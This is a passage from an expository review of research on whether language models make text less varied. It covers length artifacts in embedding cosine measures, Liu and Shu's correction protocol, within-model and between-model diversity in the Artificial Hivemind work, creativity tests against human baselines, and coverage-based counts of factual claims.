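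Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separates the two in computer code, using 61,565 public submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. Burtch represents each submission in two ways, one based on strings of code and the other an embedding from Voyage code-3, a model for searching code by what it does. To check that the two representations measure different things, Burtch wrote test programs that combined five methods with five styles of naming variables. The embeddings grouped the programs by method, while the strings grouped them by naming style.

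After ChatGPT's release, the average distance in wording between submissions to the same contest began to shrink, by 0.0017 a month relative to the earlier trend. The distance in method did not change significantly. Convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing plots, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm was unaffected. Burtch attributes this to programmers telling an assistant which method they want and leaving the rest to it. This includes the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes results reproducible. By May 2026, 92% of submissions with a seed used 42, a reference to a Douglas Adams novel.

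The evidence that methods stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. The 95% confidence interval for the monthly change in the variety of methods is −0.0021 to 0.0006, which includes a decline as steep as the one in wording. In contests where more code comments looked AI-written, submissions were also somewhat more alike in method, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording.

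### Why longer texts look more alike

Many encoders, the models that produce embeddings, compute a vector for each token and average them. This can raise the cosine between longer texts even when their sentences are no more alike. Suppose every sentence's vector is the sum of a part common to all sentences and an equally long part of its own, at right angles to everything else. Two one-sentence texts then have a cosine of 0.5. If each text has four sentences, averaging leaves the common part unchanged but halves the length of the individual part, so the cosine rises to 0.8.

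Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, that averaging each vector with randomly chosen others brings the whole set closer together. They argue that the main cause is the mixture of topics within a text, rather than its length. Length can still distort a study of homogenization, because people who write more usually touch on more topics. The choice of encoder also matters. For the same sentences, Gao and colleagues found a mean pairwise distance of about 0.8 with one popular encoder, 0.6 with another and 0.2 with a third.

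### A break in conservative speech

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago posted a study of 6,056,593 comments written between 2019 and 2025 on r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, two Reddit forums where users label their own politics. Among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives, the mean pairwise cosine similarity had been falling for years, but after ChatGPT's release it rose 0.0081 above the earlier trend. It moved far less among left-wing users of r/AskALiberal. Liu concluded that AI had compressed conservative speech more than progressive speech, and the finding held under several statistical designs.

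In November, Liu retracted the finding of asymmetric homogenization in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The conservative group's average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. The encoder, DeBERTa-v3, gives shorter texts lower similarity scores, so the shrinking looked like growing diversity. When the comments stopped shrinking, measured diversity levelled off, which was mistaken for a real break in the trend.

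Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, show this with several experiments. In one, they cut each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The writers and topics were the same at every length, but the mean cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT.

In another test, they replaced every comment with a random comment of about the same length from any group and any month. This placebo kept the lengths but removed any other link to politics or date, and it reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. Short comments might differ from long ones in content, so Liu and Shu also trimmed a single pool of 8,000 comments to the lengths seen in each group and month. In this artificial data, length alone reproduced 78% of the difference.

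To correct the measure, they sorted the comments into five length bands, computed the mean cosine within each band and averaged the five results. They also switched to encoders trained to judge sentence similarity. With the corrected measure and all six million comments, the shift among the conservatives was 0.13 standard deviations of the pre-ChatGPT monthly series (95% interval −0.21 to 0.48), compared with 0.96 on the original measure. Liu then replaced ChatGPT's release date with more than two thousand other dates, and about 40% of them gave a larger gap between right and left than the real date did.

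This result is good evidence against an effect as large as Liu first reported, since the design had an 80% chance of detecting a shift half that size. It is much weaker evidence that the two groups changed equally, because the design would probably have detected only a very large difference between them, about 3.5 standard deviations. The result also depends on the starting date. If the series starts in 2021, both camps in r/AskConservatives became more alike after ChatGPT, and the left-wing users did so more. Something may have changed in that forum, but the change doesn't follow the political pattern in the original claim.

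One change remained after the correction. Left- and right-wing comments within each forum became much more similar between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Liu and Shu don't know why. Someone comparing only 2019 with 2025 could easily have attributed this change to AI.

### Longer answers and shared news

The same error can arise when texts grow longer. Liu and Shu analysed 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. On two computing sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, the similarity between answers, as measured with the DeBERTa encoder, jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. But average answers had also grown, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, and a placebo based only on length jumped by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations on the two sites. With length held constant, no encoder showed homogenization of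 the technical sites.

Even with a sound encoder and equal lengths, texts become more alike when everyone discusses the same news. Liu and Shu studied 30 political events, from the first Trump impeachment inquiry to the assassination of Charlie Kirk. Similarity between comments in different threads rose sharply in the week of an event and the week after, and the effect was gone by the sixth week. The rise disappeared when they removed the main direction of variation in each week's embeddings, which represents the dominant topic, so people were discussing the same topic but not in a more similar way. In r/AskALiberal the largest jump came in the week of October 7, 2023, so a simple comparison of similarity before and after 2022 would count that jump as part of ChatGPT's effect.

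Whether a shared agenda counts as homogenization depends on the research question. If everybody discusses one war, the variety of topics does fall for a while. But the war caused that fall, so a study of language models needs to separate the effect of such events from the effect of the models.

### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings, and rated ten of them at medium or higher risk of errors from text length.

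| Type of encoder | Groups compared at one time | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|
| General language model, not trained for similarity | 3 of 4 at risk | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Encoder trained for sentence similarity | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The safest designs compare groups at one time with a suitable encoder. Randomized experiments are especially safe because random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, although an assistant can still make one group's texts longer. Studies over time are at greater risk with any encoder, because the length of what people write online keeps changing. Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the 12 studies over time had adjusted its similarities for length. Their risk ratings are their own judgment, based on incomplete information in four cases. A study rated at risk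 may still be right, but checking that requires its original data.

### Liu and Shu's protocol

Liu and Shu recommend that researchers take these steps before they report that a set of texts has become more alike:

1. Report the average cosine of random pairs of texts and how much of it comes from a single direction in the embeddings. In the Reddit data, random pairs averaged 0.924 under DeBERTa, and one direction accounted for 99.9% of the measure. That left almost no room for differences in meaning. As an order-2 diversity, 0.924 would mean that six million comments amount to 1.08 different ones, while the 0.111 from an encoder called mpnet would mean 9.
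2. Use an encoder trained for sentence similarity. This helps but isn't sufficient. In the truncation test, mpnet's similarities stayed nearly flat, but those of BGE, another encoder of this type, rose from 0.452 to 0.612.
3. Compare texts of similar length, or adjust for length statistically. Be careful with centering, a popular correction that subtracts the average embedding from every text and then stretches the remainders to equal length. A text close to the average has only a small remainder, and stretching it magnifies trivial differences. When Liu and Shu applied centering to a well-known experiment on AI-assisted stories, it reversed the sign of a real effect.
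4. Run the length-only placebo and publish it next to the main result. It needs no new embeddings, only a reshuffling of the existing ones.
5. Estimate how much of the change comes from a dominant topic, and test the effect of major news events directly.
6. Repeat the analysis with several encoders and starting dates. The original Reddit result shrank by two thirds, and lost its statistical significance, when the series began in 2021.
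7. Run the whole analysis on artificial data in which nothing happens. When Liu and Shu did this, the test found a "significant" break in 10–15% of runs, where it should have done so in 5%.

The advice rests on only two platforms, and Liu and Shu chose their corrected measure after seeing the error. The size and direction of the bias vary with the encoder and the texts. On Stack Exchange, mpnet's similarities *fell* with length up to about 40 words, so nobody can apply a standard correction without running the tests. Removing one embedding direction is also a crude way to separate topic from style, since a busy week can have several big stories.

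Holding length constant can also hide a real loss of variety. Liu and Shu think AI writing tools are plausibly one cause of changes in text length. If assistants lead everyone to write answers of about 150 words, the answers have become more uniform in length, and a comparison within length bands would miss this.

None of the seven steps uses human readers to check whether texts with a high cosine are alike in the way that matters. A comment in favour of a tax cut and one against it may have similar embeddings because both are about tax. A forum's mean pairwise cosine could therefore be about the same whether its members split evenly over the tax cut or agreed on it.

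## Variety within one model and across different models

When researchers pool answers from many models, as Parikh did with one-word answers, the pool may be varied because each model gives many different answers, or because the models differ from one another even though each repeats itself. Competition among chatbots can help keep culture varied only if the models differ from one another.

Ecologists use three quantities to keep these reasons apart. Within-model diversity (alpha diversity in ecology) is the average variety of a single model's answers to a prompt. Pooled diversity (gamma) is the variety of all the models' answers together. Between-model diversity (beta) is the factor by which pooling raises variety, so for effective numbers

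pooled = within × between

Between-model diversity is an effective number of models. If all the models give the same answers in the same proportions, it is 1, however many models there are. If there are ten equally weighted models and no two of them share an answer, it is 10.

### Equal totals with different causes

Two hypothetical pairs of models complete the sentence "Time is a …". In the first pair, the specialists, one model always answers "river" and the other always answers "thief". In the second pair, the twins, each model answers "river" half the time and "thief" half the time.

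| Pair | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Twins | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The pooled answers are the same in both cases, but a user who has been given a river and wants something else should act differently in each. With the specialists, asking the same model again will never help, while switching to the other always will. With the twins, switching works no better than asking again.

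Changes in market share also affect the pairs differently. If nine in ten users move to the same specialist, the effective number of metaphors users receive falls from 2 to 1.38 at order 1, but it stays at 2 if they move to the same twin.

Most real models lie between these extremes. Suppose one model answers "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10%, and the other does the reverse. Each model has a diversity of 1.38 and their pooled answers have a diversity of 2, so between-model diversity is 2/1.38, or about 1.4.

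The entropy of the pool equals the average entropy of the separate models plus the information an answer gives about which model wrote it. Order-1 diversity is e^H, where H is the entropy, so this sum becomes the product in the rule. The rule also holds at order 2 for equally weighted models if we calculate within-model diversity by averaging the models' probabilities of giving two matching answers and then dividing 1 by that average.

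### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence on both kinds of variety comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference (Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models. They took 26,070 requests with many acceptable answers from a public collection of chatbot conversations and chose 100 for the main experiment, including requests for a motto, a tip for managing coworkers and a metaphor involving time. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Jiang and colleagues then measured how similar the answers were by computing the cosines between their embeddings.

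Each model's answers to the same request were very similar. For the 25 models in the main results, the average cosine similarity between these answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and some shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word, though a match between models from one company is weak evidence of convergence across the industry.

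Rewording a request had little effect on how similar the answers were. In a test with 30 of the requests and 42 models, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between an answer to the original wording and an answer to a paraphrase. By this measure, users who phrase the same request in their own words would still get similar answers.

The paper doesn't report between-model diversity as an effective number, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The average cosine similarity was 0.88 between two answers from GPT-4o, 0.89 between two from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.75 between one from each. At order 2, diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity, which gives 1.13 within a model and 1.22 for the two models pooled. Dividing 1.22 by 1.13 gives a between-model diversity of about 1.08, on a scale where identical models score 1 and completely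 different ones score 2. The score is close to 1, but whether that means almost total convergence depends on how high two models could score when answering the same request.

### One river

Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models asked for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this claim in September 2026. The plot had reduced each embedding to two numbers. When they did the same with newer models on twelve topics, the two numbers kept only 25–41% of the variation. Their clustering programs usually found many more than two groups, but the count depended on the settings. When they ran the programs on samples of the original data that were the same size as the new data, two of the three found no more than three groups.

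Reading the answers is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 identify what each answer compares time to, using only the text. They did this for 750 new answers from 15 models and for 2,150 of the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues shared. An answer could compare time to several things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Image for time | 15 mostly newer models | 43 of the original models |
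|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

One image dominates, followed by a long tail of others that includes fire, trains, candles, glaciers and the weaver. A separate run of the labelling model, which saw only the text, almost always chose an image that the first labelling had also recorded for that answer. The labels are therefore consistent, though no person checked them all.

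After the correction, the answers look at least as uniform as Jiang and colleagues described. Many of the less common answers come from five models that tend to list several metaphors instead of choosing one. Among the 617 new answers that chose a single metaphor, the river's share rises to 85.1% and the effective number of images falls to 1.86, which is less than two equal clusters would give. Since within-model diversity can't be below 1, the effective number of distinct models on this question is at most 1.86, even though the answers came from 15 models made by three companies.

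Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the tail still matters because it shows that the models can produce other images without retraining. They also show that results for time don't generalize well to other topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the metaphors about time that they sampled, but only 23% of those about nature and 24% of those about hope, food or silence.

None of this shows that models are less varied than people. "Time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors, and Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to Heraclitus. If four people in five would also choose it, the models are reproducing human habits accurately.

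### Similar compared with what?

A cosine of 0.8 needs a baseline to be interpreted, because cosines have no natural midpoint. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity between answers to different requests, which might pair an advertisement for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two people's answers to the same question would also be far more similar than that.

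Schaeffer and colleagues propose a harder comparison, between answers to the *same* request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To find such pairs in the original data, they sorted the embeddings for 50 requests into clusters and compared answers from different clusters. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 sort the answers by main idea.

| Pairs compared | Median cosine | Share above 0.8 |
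|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled from the text) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |

Two texts therefore get most of the way to a cosine of 0.8 just by answering the same request in the same chatbot register. This also affects how to interpret the between-model diversity of 1.08 for GPT-4o and Claude. If the two models had never expressed the same idea, and their answers had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72, their diversity would still have been only 1.10 to 1.12. The scale therefore runs in practice from 1 to about 1.1, not to 2, and 1.08 is closer to the top than to the bottom.

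Cosine similarity is also a mediocre guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the first pair has the higher cosine only about 73% of the time.

Some of the original effect remains. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This is weaker evidence for the hivemind than it seems, because the comparison group excludes every pair that repeats an idea. Any population that sometimes repeats itself, including a human one, would exceed that share. The 61% also describes answers from a single model, while most pairs in the new baseline came from different models. It is therefore evidence of repetition within models, but we can infer little from it about convergence between them. Average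 similarities between different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end of that range matches the level for pairs with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also tested convergence without a cosine threshold. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many of the 25 models had produced them. The average was about eight. If each model answered in its own distinct way, all 50 answers would come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would miss any given model about 12.5% of the time, so they would include 25 × 0.875, or about 22 models. The observed average is therefore closer to what distinct models would produce than to what interchangeable ones would. Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people.

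The right baseline for claims about culture is a set of human answers to the same requests. The similarity among those answers could be higher or lower than the similarity of different ideas. People repeat one another's ideas, which would raise it, but their prose probably varies more in style than chatbots' prose does, which would lower it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests from paid online workers, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

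Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. In discussing their paper's limitations, they concede that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple and that embeddings may miss some creative variation.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also measured within-model, between-model and pooled diversity in their own set of model answers on all twelve topics. They used Rao's quadratic entropy, for which within-model and between-model diversity add up to the pooled figure instead of multiplying. Averaged over topics, diversity was 0.191 within models and 0.341 for the pool, so differences between the models' average answers account for the remaining 0.150, or 44% of the total. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models write the same thing. On the topic of time, the share is 52%, even though four in five answers mention a river.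 Much of the difference between models must therefore lie in something other than the choice of image, such as length, tone or how often they offer several options.

Their charts use a different measure of between-model diversity. They average each model's 50 embeddings to get a centroid, stretch all the centroids to the same length and compute Rao's entropy for the 15 results. This gives 0.184, which is neither the between-model term in the sum above nor the factor in the multiplicative rule. A centroid can hide differences. Suppose one model alternates between ideas at the north and south of a map, and another alternates between ideas at the east and west. Both have the same centroid, so the between-model diversity is zero by this measure, although the models never give the same answer. Counting kinds instead would give a between-model diversity of 2.

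Schaeffer and colleagues used these tools to test five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés. Another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and raised Rao's entropy for the pool from 0.341 to 0.443. The resulting answers were about a quarter shorter than answers to the original request, so greater length can't explain the gain.

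Most of the gain in diversity came from within the models. Four of the five rewordings slightly lowered the entropy of the centroids. Between-model diversity rose when measured by how many independent directions the centroids spread in, but by much less than pooled diversity did. A user who asks for something startling will get more varied answers from one model, but probably won't see much more difference between models.

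It is less clear whether the rewordings produced more ideas. When Claude Fable 5 sorted samples of the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Under the poet wording, the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the answers that could be classified, but the share of answers that fitted no recurring idea roughly doubled, from 20% to about 40%. Those answers could be many new ideas that each occurred only a few times, or familiar ideas in wording too strange to classify, and the method can't distinguish the two possibilities. The experiment weakens Jiang and colleagues' case that the remedy has to come from training, but nobody checked whether the startling metaphors were good.

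### People taking the same tests

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models directly with people on more artificial tasks, giving three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants think of creative uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

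Wenger and Kenett chose these tests because everyone's answers have the same format. If models wrote stories in one recognizable style, embeddings might reflect that style rather than the content, whereas a list of nouns leaves little room for style. They used only one model from each of seven developers in their statistical tests so that related models wouldn't inflate the similarity.

Wenger and Kenett found that the models were individually at least as original as the people, but answers varied much less from model to model than from person to person. This gap remained after they controlled for differences in how people and models structured their answers. Telling the models to be more creative narrowed it slightly.

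Wenger and Kenett's study is better evidence than the hivemind study that models vary less than people, because it has a human baseline. It also compares groups at one time, which avoids the drift in text length that misled Liu. To guard against workers who use chatbots, Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of the original 114 participants as suspected bots. They also collected human answers to the same tests from before chatbots were common, so they could repeat the comparison.

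The study treats each model as one member of a population, like a person, so it compares pooled variety. A low result could mean that different developers' models share the same tendencies, or that each model produces few ideas and these happen to overlap. For a public divided evenly among seven assistants, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. But people who all use the same assistant would probably get even more similar answers, since Jiang and colleagues found higher cosine similarity between answers from the same model than between answers from different models.

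The comparison is hard to make fair because each person drew on different life experience, while every model received the same generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. Real users supply context, such as their job or the other guests at the party they are planning. The seven models' answers might be less alike if the prompts included such context. The small effect of paraphrasing in Jiang and colleagues' data suggests that rewording alone won't make the answers less alike, but a paraphrase adds no information about the user.

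### Are models growing more alike?

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), including Wenger, examined whether models' answers became more similar over time. They gave 68 models, released by 12 developers between March 2023 and July 2026, a ten-object version of the alternative uses test and the 100 requests from the hivemind study. They divided the release dates into nine consecutive periods and measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between answers from different developers' models within each period.

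On the alternative uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the hivemind requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the result didn't depend on which model represented each developer, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections, and the trend was downward on both tasks every time.

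Two features of the design make the fall hard to interpret. First, each model answered each prompt only once. The expected distance between single answers from two models is the average of the models' Rao entropies plus half the squared distance between their centroids, so a fall in either term lowers the total. If the twins from the beginning of this section both started always answering "river", the distance between their answers would drop to zero, even though the models were already identical. We therefore can't tell from Patel and colleagues' data whether models have converged on one another or each has become more repetitive. Fifty answers from each model to each prompt would be enough to tell.

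The other problem is that Patel and colleagues did not control for the length of the lists. They embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text, and a longer list covers more topics, which can by itself raise the cosine similarity. In the simplified averaging example given earlier, making the lists 50% longer would lower the distance from 0.50 to 0.40. Real encoders don't follow that example exactly, and Patel and colleagues used one trained to compare sentences, which reduces the risk. But the larger fall occurred on the task where the number of items was not fixed, so counting the uses in each list would be a valuable check.

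The set of models also changed over the three years. The early periods contain few models, and the later ones include models from new developers. Patel and colleagues leave the effect of model size to future work. In Parikh's census, a similar trend became indistinguishable from chance when the comparison was limited to models of similar size.

The answers Schaeffer and colleagues collected allow a rough check on whether individual models have become more repetitive. In their mostly newer group of models, the average cosine similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. The two studies' topics and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but a large increase in repetition within models would probably have shown up.

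## Variety in factual claims

Someone who asks a language model about the Berlin Wall wants claims, such as when it fell and why East Germany built it. If a million people ask and all get the same twenty claims, whatever else historians know about the wall may stop circulating. Metaphors and creative uses for a hammer reveal little about what people learn from language models. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud et al., 2025) defines epistemic diversity as the variety of claims about the world in a set of model outputs, counting different wordings of the same claim as one.

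Epistemic diversity is different from accuracy. A model that always gives Claude Shannon's correct birthplace has a diversity of 1 on that question, while a useless model that makes up a new birthplace every time scores far higher.

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, propose a rival definition that counts only valid answers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten samples the models gave only Euclid's. In a hundred stories about a famous physicist, models covered about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list and most often chose Einstein. Human writers might also choose Einstein, but the experiment had no human comparison. Errors can't raise the score under this definition, but someone must first list the valid answers, which is feasible for physicists but not for every true statement about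 democracy.

Kirsten and colleagues also distinguish what a model produces by default from what it can produce when asked repeatedly. In ten ordinary samples, models gave on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. They gave many more when the researchers kept asking for new names and ruled out the earlier ones. In the most extreme case, ordinary sampling had found only 1% of the variety found by this procedure. The procedure also produced errors, and 71% of the names from one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

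### Samples of unequal size

Larger samples contain more kinds of claims, so a model that writes more looks more varied than one that writes less. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, note that sample size affects all Hill numbers, though less so at higher orders.

Cutting unequal samples to the same size makes differences in variety look smaller than they are. Suppose one model draws from 100 equally common claims and another from 200. A hundred draws produce about 63 different claims from the first model and 79 from the second, so the second model appears only 25% more varied even though it draws from twice as many claims.

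Comparing samples with the same coverage is better. Coverage is the share of a model's true distribution that belongs to claims already in the sample. After 100 draws, the first model's coverage is 63%. The second model takes about 200 draws to reach 63%, producing 127 different claims, twice as many as the first. Chao and colleagues show that the doubling property holds at equal coverage for Hill numbers of every order.

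While breaking codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate coverage without knowing what the sample missed. *On species richness and rarefaction* presents the idea as a proof. The last claim in the sample was new when it arrived only if it appears exactly once in the whole sample. Since the order of the claims is arbitrary, any of them could have come last, so the probability that the last one was new is about f₁/n, where n is the number of claims and f₁ is the number that appear once. Coverage is therefore about 1 − f₁/n.

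This describes the sample just before the last claim arrived. Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, adjust it for the full sample by using f₂, the number of claims that appear twice:

C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

For a sample of 1,000 claims in which 200 appear once and 80 appear twice, the last fraction is 199,800/199,960, or 0.9992, so the adjustment has little effect in a sample this large. The coverage is 80.02%, which means the next claim from this model has about a one-in-five chance of being new.

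Researchers then cut the more complete samples down until all have the same coverage, a procedure called rarefaction. Formulas give the average result over all possible random cuts, so researchers don't have to discard particular claims.

Rarefaction can change which of two samples appears richer in species. Chao and Jost list beetle counts from two sites in Osa, Costa Rica. A regrown forest yielded 140 species among 976 beetles, and an old forest yielded 112 among 237. By the formula above, the first sample covers 93% of its beetle community and the second only 65%. If we cut the first sample to 65% coverage, about 31 species remain, against 112 in the old forest. Cutting it to 237 beetles instead would leave about 70 species and understate the difference.

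Some statisticians dislike rarefaction because it discards data. According to *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016), an estimator that uses the full sample can always have lower average error than a rarefied one. This is a good reason not to use rarefaction to estimate the total number of claims a model could make. For comparing models, Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) argue that Hill numbers at equal coverage are more robust than the alternatives. The resulting numbers are meaningful only relative to others at the same coverage.

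### From essays to claims

Wright and colleagues applied these methods to 27 models from four families: Qwen, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT. They chose 155 topics. Some were general, such as universal basic income, and others, such as K-pop and the Dreyfus affair, were each tied to one of 12 countries. They inserted each topic into 200 prompt templates from real ChatGPT conversations, leaving out templates for fiction. Each model answered every prompt once from memory and once with excerpts from web pages in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This produced 1.7 million answers.

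A Llama model split the answers into short claims, working on three sentences at a time. This produced 70 million claims, or about 41 per answer. A program then checked which claims were the same.

Embeddings are poor at telling whether two claims mean the same thing. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added have a cosine similarity of 0.94. Wright and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the six most similar earlier claims for each new claim. They then used a second model to check whether the new claim and any of those six entailed each other, meaning that each followed from the other. If so, the new claim joined the earlier claim's cluster. Otherwise, it started a new cluster. They counted each cluster as one kind of claim and computed the Hill number of order 1 for each model and topic at equal coverage.

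### More varied claims, but fewer than a web search finds

Newer models produced more varied claims than older ones in all of the four families except Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's claims were more than five times as diverse as those of its predecessor, GPT-4o.

All the models produced less diverse claims than a web search. Wright and colleagues searched Google for the bare name of each topic and split up to 40 of the top pages into claims in the same way. The average effective number of claims was 3,110 for search and 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model they tested. The gap at equal coverage may be wider, because some of the search samples were less complete than the models' and could not be cut to match.

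Retrieval closed part of the gap. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between language models, the effective number was about 940 when they answered from memory and 1,600 when they had web excerpts. The excerpts came from the same searches as the baseline, so part of this gain comes from models repeating what the search had found. Across the 12 countries and the general topics, the gain from retrieval was larger where the search results were more varied (correlation 0.73). Topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China gained more than most.

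Larger models were less diverse. With version and setting held fixed, small models scored about 1,130, medium ones 910 and large ones 720. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and therefore concentrate on fewer continuations. But small models also tend to make more factual errors, and each new error counts as a new claim. Without checking whether the claims are true, we can't tell whether the extra diversity of small models reflects broader knowledge or more varied errors.

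Wright and colleagues also matched the claims that models made from memory to the English and local Wikipedia articles on each topic, for eight countries with an active Wikipedia in the local language. The claims that matched the English article were significantly more diverse than those that matched the local one in five of the eight countries, and the reverse was not true in any of them.

This shows that people who ask in English mostly get the English-language account. It is weaker evidence that the models lack local knowledge, because all the prompts were in English. A model might give a more Brazilian account of the Paraguayan War if someone asked in Portuguese. The software may also miss more matches between languages than within English. If the English article is longer, it also contains more claims to match.

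### Errors in the count

To check the splitting and clustering, Wright and colleagues had people label small samples, then used a language model that roughly agreed with them to grade thousands more. The splitting scored 4.69 out of 5 for quality, with one missed claim for every four passages. Clusters scored 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims belonged together, but about 14% of the isolated claims that closely resembled a cluster should have been in it.

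Such errors make some claims look unique when they aren't. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, studied the same problem in DNA data, where a misread sequence looks like a new species. In virus samples from pig faeces, they estimated that only 2,831 of 8,025 apparent singletons were real. Correcting for this reduced the sample's order-1 diversity from 8,289 to 3,250. They estimate the true number of singletons from how many kinds were seen two, three and four times, and the same could be done for claims. False singletons also distort coverage. If 50 of the 200 singletons in the earlier example restated more common claims, the coverage would be 85%.

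These errors can distort the rankings because mutual entailment is strict and its effect on scores depends on style. "The Berlin Wall fell on November 9, 1989" entails "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but not the other way around, so the two count as different claims. A model that is sometimes precise and sometimes vague therefore looks more diverse than one that always gives only the year. Web pages by different people probably vary in precision even more, which could exaggerate the advantage of search. Sarah Masud, one of the researchers, confirmed in a recorded PyCon DE talk, *Tracking Knowledge Diversity in LLM-Generated Responses*, that the fineness of the clusters affects the findings.

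I think a bigger problem is that the score combines variety within an answer with variety between answers.

At 41 claims per answer, a model that gave every user the same essay would have a diversity score of 41, although all the users would learn the same things. If the next version gave everyone the same essay of 82 claims, the score would double. Comparing the samples at equal coverage can't correct this, because both would be complete. Wright and colleagues capped answers at 2,100 tokens, but answers under the cap can still differ in length, so part of the rise in diversity across releases may come from longer answers. The actual scores are far above 41, so the models don't repeat a single essay.

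Claims from the same answer also violate the coverage formula's assumption that draws are independent. For animals caught in traps, Chao and colleagues describe an alternative, counting how many traps contain each species. The equivalent here would be to count how many answers contain each claim.

The search baseline could understate or overstate the variety of claims people find by searching. It used one query per topic, while the models got 200 prompts, and it ran from the United States, which may have left out sources that people elsewhere would see. Running more queries from more countries would probably find more variety. But the baseline also counts the fortieth result as much as the first and gives long pages more weight. Pages averaged 12,836 tokens, with a median of 2,132, so a few very long pages may supply much of the variety. If most people read only the first results, 3,110 overstates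 the variety of the claims they see.

The study included no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest model, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. The finding that search produces more varied claims than every model tested may therefore not hold for current assistants, especially those that search the web themselves.

### Why three studies find three different trends

In three studies that measured different things, Wright and colleagues found that claims became more varied across releases, Patel and colleagues found that creative answers became more alike, and Parikh found no general trend in one-word answers after accounting for model size.

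| | Wright and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Parikh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | factual claim | whole answer | single word |
| Prompts | informational writing on 155 topics | uses for objects; 100 open-ended requests | 96 categories |
| Answers per model | 200 per topic | 1 per prompt | up to 8 per prompt |
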